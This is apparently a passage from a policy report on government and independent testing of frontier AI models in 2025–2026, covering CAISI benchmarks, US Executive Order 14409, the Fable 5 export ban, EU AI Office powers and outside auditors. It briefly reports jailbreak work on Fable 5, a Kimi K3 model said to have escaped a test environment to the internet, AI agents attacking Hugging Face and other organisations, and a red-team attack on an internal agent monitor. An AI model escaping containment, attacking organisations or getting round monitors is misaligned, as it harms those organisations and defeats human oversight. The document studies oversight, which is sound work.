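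The gaps in ability were less uniform. In December 2025 the centre published an evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released the month before. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* gives the percentage of tasks that each model solved:

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
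| Cyber security (CVE-Bench) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 50.5 | 36.7 |
| Cyber security (Cybench) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Verified) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.3 | 89.0 |
| Knowledge in several languages (MMMLU) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 83.2 | 82.2 |
| Science (GPQA) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 83.8 | 79.3 |
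| Mathematics (SMT 2025) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 93.1 | 86.2 |
| Mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 84.3 | 77.6 |

The best American model was far ahead of the Chinese models in cyber security, but barely ahead in general knowledge. Kimi K2 Thinking scored higher than any other model on one mathematics test. The centre called it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, which is fair for most of the tests but understates Kimi's gain of about 14 points on CVE-Bench.

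Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the DeepSeek results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said they showed that "American AI dominates". That is true of the best American models, whose parameters are private. But gpt-oss, the only American model in the table that anyone can download, scored lower than DeepSeek V3.1 on six of the eight tests and lower than Kimi K2 Thinking on seven. A company that wanted to run a model on its own computers would have got better performance from the Chinese models on most of these tests, although the security results might still have deterred it.

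Lutnick also said that the report showed why relying on "foreign AI" was dangerous. The only foreign models the centre had tested were DeepSeek's, so its results provide no evidence about French or Canadian ones. The cost finding rests on one American model, which did similar work to DeepSeek's best model for 35% less. The propaganda test covered only Chinese government narratives, so a model that did well on it might still repeat another government's falsehoods.

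These objections don't invalidate the measurements, and the centre published enough detail for outsiders to see where the minister's claims went beyond them. But a government tester is less credible when a minister announces its findings as a national victory, and many readers would have learned of the results through his framing. The South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2025), for example, reported "adversary AI" as the report's own description of Chinese models.

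### How far behind, and how dangerous

The centre also combines its benchmarks into one scale, using an approach inspired by item response theory. Exam boards use this theory to estimate the ability of each candidate and the difficulty of each question together. If one model scores Δ points more than another, its odds of solving a given task are higher by a factor of

10^(Δ/400)

A 400-point lead therefore means ten times the odds of solving a task, and a 200-point lead means about three times the odds. If a model solves a task half the time, a model 200 points ahead would solve it about 76% of the time.

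On this scale, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) placed the model about eight months behind the frontier. The UK institute, which looked only at cyber tasks, placed the same model and GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind. The two estimates are compatible because the American one averages over five subjects. The British figure is the one needed to estimate how long defenders have before criminals can download a dangerous hacking tool.

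In July 2026 the two institutes jointly tested Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3. Moonshot had released it as an online service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The assessment came out on 23 July, before the weights were published, so the testers had to use a hosted version, which limited them to a few cyber tests. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) mentions no agreement with Moonshot.

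One of the tests, ExploitBench, has 41 tasks based on flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. A model gets credit for each stage of an attack, from triggering a crash to running arbitrary code on the victim's computer. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, but never reached the last stage. The leading models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

Kimi K3 also attempted The Last Ones, the simulated company network that the UK institute had used for Mythos Preview. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate from 0.3% to 45%.

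The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, but Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A criminal with ordinary access might therefore get more help from Kimi K3 than from a stronger American model that refuses. Better safeguards would make little difference once the weights are public, because users can get around them, as NIST noted in its report on GLM-5.2.

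### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Its text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order's purpose, stated in the first section, is to encourage AI and avoid "overly burdensome regulation" while dealing with new threats to national security. The second section covers defending computer networks. Among other things, it has the Treasury set up a clearinghouse where agencies and companies coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. The fourth directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

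Section 3 deals with testing and has three clauses.

Clause (a) requires a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) share the work, and consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST. The NSA director then makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. It is not entirely clear whether he sets the threshold, applies it to each model or does both. A proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, an American policy research organisation, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), takes it to mean both. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may not find out how its own model did.

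Clause (b) requires a voluntary framework under which a developer can do three things:

1. Ask the government whether a model it is still developing meets the definition of a covered frontier model.
2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The government must protect the developer's secrets.
3. Work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure such as power grids.

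The 30-day period therefore comes before the model's release to selected partners, who may have it for some time before the public does. An unsigned draft allowed 90 days, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The American maximum is close to the 20 business days in the EU's code, but because the wording is "up to" 30 days, the actual period could be much shorter, such as five days.

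Clause (c) prevents anyone from reading the section as authority for compulsory licensing or clearance of new models. It restricts only what officials can do under section 3 and does not remove their powers under other laws.

Section 5 requires agencies to carry out the order with whatever money Congress has provided. It gives nobody a right to enforce the order in court, so a developer that thought the NSA had misjudged its model could not rely on the order to sue.

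The order does not mention the US centre. *AISN #75*, a newsletter from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, cites reports that the centre was left out because officials pushed for traditional national security agencies to take the lead. Sharing the work among several agencies may make it harder for outsiders to tell who is responsible. In August, a letter from the U.S. Senate (2026) about access to models went to three cabinet secretaries and three White House officials.

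Critics also questioned how voluntary the scheme is. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that the NSA applies the label through "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". Breaking Defense (2026) wrote that developers cannot opt out of the agency's assessment. Developers can still refuse to hand over a model, and the label does not in itself oblige them to do anything. But without access, the NSA could test only what a developer had already released, so the result would come too late to affect that release.

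The agencies had until 1 August to finalise the benchmark and the framework, but have not publicly explained how either works. In August five Democratic senators complained of "opaque standards" for judging whether a model threatens national security, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office. In October the Federation of American Scientists wrote that there was still no public definition of a covered frontier model and no explicit criteria for choosing trusted partners.

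Even a well-designed scheme would create a security risk. The Congressional Research Service warned that federal computer systems could become a target for attackers if they held sensitive details of the most powerful models.

### The suspension of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and the more capable Mythos 5 to a limited group. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic decided that it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone.

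The government has not published its evidence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the concern, and officials had described a possible jailbreak to the company only verbally. The method was to ask Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration in which the model identified a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and said that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could also find them.

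Administration officials described a much more serious problem, telling Fox Business that experts at Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model (Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Amazon would not discuss what it had told the government. Without the technical report, outsiders can't tell which description is more accurate, or whether both sides were talking about the same demonstration.

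Some early coverage connected the ban to the UK institute. Xander Davies, who leads its red team, had reported "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. His team took a few hours to get harmful answers to single questions, and two more days to make the model sometimes carry out several steps of an attack. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that it was unclear whether this work had prompted the ban, and that The Wall Street Journal had named Amazon's report as the cause. Anthropic's claim that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak sounds more reassuring than Davies's statement, but the two are compatible.

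The decision may also have depended on how Anthropic behaved. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, and officials felt it could have avoided the ban by engaging more seriously. A source close to Anthropic said the government had asked it to take the model down within 90 minutes without giving details, and that the company had never refused to fix anything. If the officials' account is right, a more cooperative company with an equally dangerous model might have kept it on the market.

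The legal basis is also uncertain because the government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) considers the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 the most likely authority. Under this law, the Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. It has often sent such "is informed" letters to chipmakers, usually about specific customers. Just Security called this one's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreigner in the world.

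Just Security links these letters to the risk of weapons of mass destruction, but four members of Congress, two from each party, understood that the department had instead relied on a rule about military intelligence. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), they asked for the factual basis of the department's finding and the names of the outside evaluators who had contributed to it. They also asked whether the department had judged other companies' models by the same standard.

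The department did not need Executive Order 14409, whichever rule it used. The government had just said it did not intend to license AI models under the order, and then imposed a licence requirement on two of them under an older law. Anthropic said it supports giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in statute and "grounded in technical facts".

The department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, and access began to return the next day (The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). Anthropic had trained new classifiers to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic said the classifiers would block it 99.9% of the time but would also flag harmless requests for coding help more often.

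The US centre tested both the old and the new safeguards, and Anthropic says the centre's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the Commerce Department's own testers thought highly of safeguards that the department had treated as grounds for a ban. The quotation comes from the company that the centre tested, and the main account of the UK institute's work on GPT-5 likewise comes from that model's developer. A published assessment from the centre would have let outsiders judge whether the ban was justified.

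### Directors, money and silence

The centre lost two directors in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. Transformer reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. Khanna (2026), a letter from the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, calls Fall's departure a resignation in one place and an ousting in another. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director. In November the centre still had no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

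The Associated Press puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's. If each employee cost $250,000 a year, including computing and overheads, the centre could afford 40 people, far fewer than the hundreds in Stein and colleagues' estimate. OpenAI, one of the companies it tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. On 26 June Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". He argued that publishing findings helps other researchers, and that the centre's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. His argument is hard for the administration to dismiss, because those reports supported its policy of promoting American AI.

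The halt was partial, since the joint report on Kimi K3 appeared in July. But Khanna complained in August that the centre's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer included results on propaganda and censorship. The December 2025 evaluation had reported them in detail. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when testers questioned it in Chinese, compared with 7% in English. A business that read only the later reports would not learn whether a newer model had the same tendency.

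Khanna also asked how the department would respond to an outside researcher's report that Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August and reached the open internet. He wanted answers by 1 September on this, the directors' departures and the halt in publishing.

### Interference or prominence

The White House had reportedly asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. It did not respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre and pointed instead to the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump had announced on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force with three other officials, including the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The force reports directly to the president and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

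People who suspect political interference can point to two decisions. The White House removed a director who had worked for Anthropic, which the Pentagon had declared a supply chain risk two months earlier. The administration then limited what the centre could publish. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter justifies secrecy and draws attention away from consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. If the White House also chose which findings to release, outsiders could not tell whether favourable results were representative.

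The more generous interpretation is that the centre had little influence where it was, and that a White House office could help it get money, staff and the attention of officials who can act on its findings. Some of its results may also be too useful to attackers to be published.

The British case suggests that closeness to political leaders is not the main problem. The UK institute also works close to the prime minister, but it has still published results that were awkward for developers, and an account of its own July failure. The American centre has moved closer to political leaders while publishing less. Among the changes reported by November, the halt in publishing and the turnover of directors look more like interference than a result of greater prominence, and the centre's budget did not yet show the promised benefits of that prominence. However, the officials' motives remain unknown,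 and the centre was still doing public work in October, when it and the NSA and CISA issued its practices for AI incidents.

The centre's future role is also unclear because other testers are taking over parts of its work. Gottheimer and Lawler's bill would make the NSA responsible for compulsory pre-release reviews. The White House Accord encourages companies to hire independent auditors. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a technology and civil rights nonprofit, asked the Associated Press what role was left for government testing in that case.

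### Secret tests and outside assessors

Hiding the tasks in a test of hacking ability is reasonable because it protects secret knowledge and keeps developers from training on the questions. These reasons don't require the NSA to hide the threshold, which models exceeded it or the number of attempts. The UK institute publishes such figures for named models without releasing its test networks.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Readers knew to discount part of the Zero Energy result because the UK institute had disclosed the misconfigured router. If the NSA's benchmark had a similar fault, independent experts would be unable to find it, and a developer might have to accept a label based on the faulty benchmark.

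The Federation of American Scientists wants to reduce this risk by having a second technical body check the NSA's work. Its October proposal, by Mingyan Liu, would give this role to federally funded research and development centres, which are nonprofits that do technical work under long-term government contracts. Liu names four candidates, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The Pentagon would appoint qualified centres as assessors, and government agencies would still make the final decision. Separately, NIST would publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, based on what an organisation does.

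These research centres already have secure buildings, cleared staff and experience in cyber security, so they could see a classified benchmark without years of preparation. Limits on their outside work also keep them from depending on AI developers for money. Carnegie Mellon had already developed ExploitBench, which the American and British institutes used to test Kimi K3. Liu acknowledges that adding an assessor would take time and resources but considers this manageable. Having to examine every model within the same 30 days as the NSA would be a more serious problem. The assessor could avoid most of the delay by checking the benchmark once, and again whenever the NSA changed it.

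The proposal does less to protect testing from politicians. The research centres are independent of developers, but they depend on the Pentagon for contracts, and the NSA is part of the Pentagon. Liu counts their existing relationships with the testing agencies as a strength, but those relationships could also make an assessor reluctant to tell an important client that its benchmark was wrong. The agencies would keep the final decision, so they could overrule a critical assessment, and the public might never hear of it.

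Publishing the criteria for trusted partners would be easier and could help sooner. Early access to a powerful model is valuable, and without published criteria, a company that the government turned down can't tell whether it lacked adequate security or the right political connections. Publication would also improve the assessments. If each assessor had to publish a short unclassified statement on whether the benchmark was sound and whether the agencies had followed its advice, Congress could see when the agencies had overruled the assessor.

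## The EU AI Office's legal powers

The EU AI Office can demand access to a company's private model, and the company can be fined if it refuses. The UK institute and the US centre have no such power, and the NSA can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. The Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. By early December it had sent developers many questions, but the Commission had not announced any evaluation or fine under these rules.

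### Which models the strictest rules cover

The Act sets extra duties for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* gives the Act's definition of systemic risk. The risk must come specifically from the high-impact capabilities of such models and significantly affect the EU market, through the models' wide reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through products that other companies build on the model.

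That definition is hard to apply to a new model, so the Act also presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in Hawley and Blumenthal's American bill. The developer must notify the Commission but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it is as capable as those above it.

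The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the main dangers as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Covering threats to fundamental rights gives the Office a wider remit than the UK institute, which the British government told not to work on bias and discrimination.

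Article 55 gives the developers of these models four duties. They must evaluate their models with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing (the Act's term for red-teaming). They must assess and reduce systemic risks from the models' development, sale or use. They must report serious incidents to the Office without undue delay, and they must protect the models and the computers they run on from attack.

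### From an alert to a fine

Articles 90 to 93 set out the Office's powers, and Article 101 covers fines. Under Article 90, a scientific panel of 60 independent experts can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The alert must give reasons. This lets people outside both the Commission and the company start an inquiry, but the panel first met only shortly before enforcement began.

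Article 91 lets the Commission request a developer's technical documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. The panel can also prompt a request, according to Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*. A developer that does not respond, or gives an incomplete or misleading answer, can be fined, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.

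The official text in the European Commission's *Article 92* allows the Office to test a model to check compliance when the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from the panel. The Office must first consult the AI Board, where the member states sit. It may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about the company's own tests and safeguards before it asks for access. The Office therefore needs specific grounds to test a model, whereas Gottheimer and Lawler's bill in the United States would set up routine testing of every new model.

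The European Commission set out how such a test would work in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August. Access may include the source code, the model's weights and the computers that host it. Testers may inspect and change the system's state while they use it, and may receive every level of access that the developer's employees have. This is at least as much access as the highest of the three levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argued that outside evaluations need this kind of access because queries alone can miss hidden risks.

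The regulation also bars developers from imposing technical limits that materially hinder a test, so a company could not comply by offering a connection too slow for long agent tasks. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the testers do. A developer with those logs could collect the test questions and train its next model on them.

The Commission can have independent experts run an evaluation. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, by public procurement or directly from the scientific panel. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert but has no veto.

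If a test reveals a serious problem, Article 93 lets the Commission require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. In urgent cases, if there is a risk of serious damage and preliminary grounds to think the developer broke the Act, the Commission can impose interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

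Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, and a start-up with almost no sales up to €15 million. The grounds include breaking the Act's duties, withholding information, refusing access for an evaluation and ignoring a corrective measure. Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in up to 50 pages. The Commission generally has five years to impose a fine, but each request for information or access restarts that period, up to a maximum of ten years.

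### Unreleased models

The Commission can evaluate AI models before release, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The Commission says the Office will work with specialist evaluators to assess the most advanced models before they reach the EU market. But technology companies dispute whether the rules apply before launch, according to *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

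The Commission can cite Article 55, which covers risks that arise during a model's development. A power to keep a model off the market would also mean little if it began only after release. However, that power comes from the implementing regulation, which can't give the Commission more than the Act does, so the EU's courts may have to decide whether the Commission can act before release. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. If it doesn't, the Office would have no authority over some of the summer's worst failures.

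The Act also gives developers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, according to EUbusiness. GPT-5 was released five days after the 2025 cutoff, so it does not qualify for the extra time.

### Outside evaluators in the Code of Practice

Article 55 requires developers to test their models but doesn't require them to use outside evaluators. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily sign to show that they comply. Under Article 55, a company that doesn't sign must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

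In the Code's Safety and Security chapter, signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. Evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, experience of testing models, and adequate security. The developer must give them enough access, information and time. There are two exceptions:

1. The new model is as safe as, or safer than, a suitable earlier model with respect to the risk in question.
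2. The developer searched early for qualified evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The first exception means that minor updates don't need a full outside test. But the developer makes the comparison itself, largely from its own results, and a new version can be noticeably more capable, as the UK institute found with Claude Mythos Preview. The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but the Code could then require the least of developers when outside testing is hardest to get.

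Nobody has yet settled who qualifies as an external evaluator, though the European Commission has held a workshop to help it develop the requirements. In November 2026 its vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, told Portuguese journalists that the Act obliges companies with very capable models to have outside experts test them. Her statement fits the Code better than it fits Article 55, and a company that hasn't signed the Code could dispute it.

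### The first four months

The Commission used its new powers within weeks. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which can't be the date of the first requests if Borak reported them on 26 August.

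According to Mondaq, there were two sets of requests. One went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the Office. The other concerned safety and security and reportedly went to developers of some of the most advanced models, though the Commission did not name them. Nemko Digital, a compliance company, says that in this second set the Commission asked developers how they protect their models from theft by people or other AI systems, what access they give outside evaluators, and what they do about the evaluators' safety recommendations. The answers could tell the Office more about private testing than the public knows.

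It is less clear whether companies had to answer. Mondaq calls the requests legally binding, but Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in Europe, says they were titled "Simple request for information". Elsewhere in the Act, a company can ignore a simple request and risks a fine only if it replies with false or misleading information. Lawfare reads Article 91 as having no such exemption, so a developer that ignored a request under it would be taking a considerable risk. Virkkunen said in November that all the companies had replied and that the Office was analysing the answers, so the question has had little practical effect so far.

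On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks on other organisations. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had since changed, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but the Commission still lacked a complete picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She thought developers sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing, in which case a duty to report wouldn't reveal the incidents they had missed.

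Some descriptions make enforcement sound more advanced than it is. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Euronews wrote in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. But almost four weeks later, Virkkunen said the Commission could still open investigations, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

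### The people who would do the testing

The Office had more than 140 staff before enforcement began, including more than 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cyber security. Fortune (2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Even if all of them joined the safety unit, it would have about 80 people, compared with more than 100 technical staff at the UK institute. The EU unit's staff also have to read developers' safety frameworks, model reports and incident reports, so only some can spend their time on tests.

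The Office can get outside help. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, became its lead scientific adviser and will support its testing work. The European Commission has also invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, and one part of the contract covers the safety and security of AI agents. The Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, invited experts to an Office workshop on embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. The Office wants to discuss what qualifications these evaluators should have, how long they should stay and what they may publish. It already has a legal right to employee-level access but is still working out how evaluators should use it.

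### Does compulsion produce better tests?

The best argument for compulsory access is that the developer can't withdraw it after an unwelcome result. The UK institute had no legal remedy when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. The Office could insist on testing a model again after an update and demand internal information that testers with voluntary access can only request.

The right is weaker for models that a company doesn't sell in Europe. Bertuzzi reports that European authorities, including the EU's cyber security agency, obtained limited access to Anthropic's Mythos only after intense lobbying. That was before the Office's powers took effect, but a developer could still avoid a European test by keeping its model out of Europe. The American government could also forbid a company to share a model, and its June 2026 ban on foreign access to two Anthropic models would presumably have covered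 European inspectors.

Compulsion may also make developers less open. Bertuzzi writes that OpenAI and Anthropic had favoured testing by the UK institute because it has no regulatory power. Any company would rather deal with a tester who can't fine it, so this preference doesn't prove that a compulsory test would be worse. But a company that expects a fine may not cooperate as closely as OpenAI did with the British testers of GPT-5. It may answer only the questions in the formal request and send every reply through its lawyers. The structured dialogue is supposed to allow a freer exchange, but under the implementing regulation even an invitation to one restarts the five-year time limit for fines, so a cautious lawyer would treat the dialogue as part of the case.

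Developers are still talking to the Commission, however. Two days before the Commission's powers took effect, officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed it on their incidents, according to The Financial Express. The Office has also opened an anonymous channel for whistleblowers, which could reveal some information that a company's lawyers leave out. The two kinds of testing can coexist, because a developer can cooperate freely with the British testers and still answer to the Office.

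A shortage of skilled testers is the more immediate problem. An unskilled team with full access to a model's weights may learn less than a skilled team that can only send prompts. Hiring outside firms would help, but many of the most experienced private evaluators have worked with the large developers, and the Commission must count recent contracts against their independence. The Commission may have to choose less experienced evaluators if it applies this rule strictly, but a loose reading could allow a developer's recent contractor to evaluate that developer's model on the Commission's behalf.

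## Private and nonprofit evaluators

Governments could leave model testing to private firms and nonprofits, and limit their own role to setting standards, licensing the evaluators or checking their work. By late 2026 the White House, several American states and the largest AI companies had backed versions of this idea. But developers still mostly chose their own evaluators and decided what those evaluators could see.

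### Auditing companies as well as models

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) sets out a plan for auditing frontier AI developers. Miles Brundage led policy research at OpenAI before he launched AVERI, the organisation behind the plan, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The plan defines frontier AI auditing as outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. For both tasks, auditors would rely on deep, secure access to information that the company doesn't publish.

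A test such as Zero Energy measures what one model can do. An auditor would also ask how the developer protects the model from theft, what its staff do when a monitor raises an alarm, and who decides that a model is ready for release. Audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by models, theft of models or user data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

Auditors would see a model's internals, how the company trained it, how the company divides its computing power between projects, and records of how managers make decisions. They would also interview staff. For the most sensitive material, a few auditors could read documents on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or AI software could summarise the documents for them.

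The plan has four "AI Assurance Levels", which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | What the auditor does | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Relies heavily on the company's information and mainly assesses a particular system | The best existing practice, recommended for all frontier AI |
| 2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
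| 3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted and examines the full range of systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Can also rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

A company that set out to deceive its auditors might succeed at any level below the top one. Because a developer can change a model within days of an audit, reports at every level would state the conditions under which their conclusions hold, and the conclusions would lapse when those conditions changed.

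Brundage and colleagues don't want to rely on government alone because it may lack the technical expertise, capacity and agility to keep standards high. That concern fits the small US centre better than the UK institute. The argument also rests on present shortages, which more public money could reduce. Several co-authors work for organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, that could gain business from more auditing. Their plan calls for a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, but the government would give final approval to its standards.

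### How evaluators work with developers now

METR, the nonprofit whose time-horizon results the UK institute used to check its own, has gone beyond testing single models. In February and March 2026, it assessed the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would intentionally cause harm within those companies. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. METR gave each company a private report before publishing a joint one. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control.

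METR has also disagreed with a developer in public. In May it reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks from its models and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey of Anthropic staff about using the models. METR (2026) thought the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and imprecise questions. Five months later Anthropic gave METR more access. This is one case, at a time of intense public pressure, but it shows that an evaluator can criticise a developer without losing access.

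Evaluators have usually tested models through a remote connection. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that remote testing misses risks from how developers use models internally, and that evaluators should work inside the company. METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026, when one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. The employee found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about.

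The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigated OpenAI's agents after the attack on Hugging Face. They had six days on site and could neither question the model involved nor directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that this analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. According to RBC-Ukraine's summary of Reuters' reporting, OpenAI also changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report, although the researchers said its main conclusions had survived.

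### The promises of September 2026

After the summer's incidents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI promised evaluators "employee-like access".

In private, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators published as late as 5 October, according to two people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

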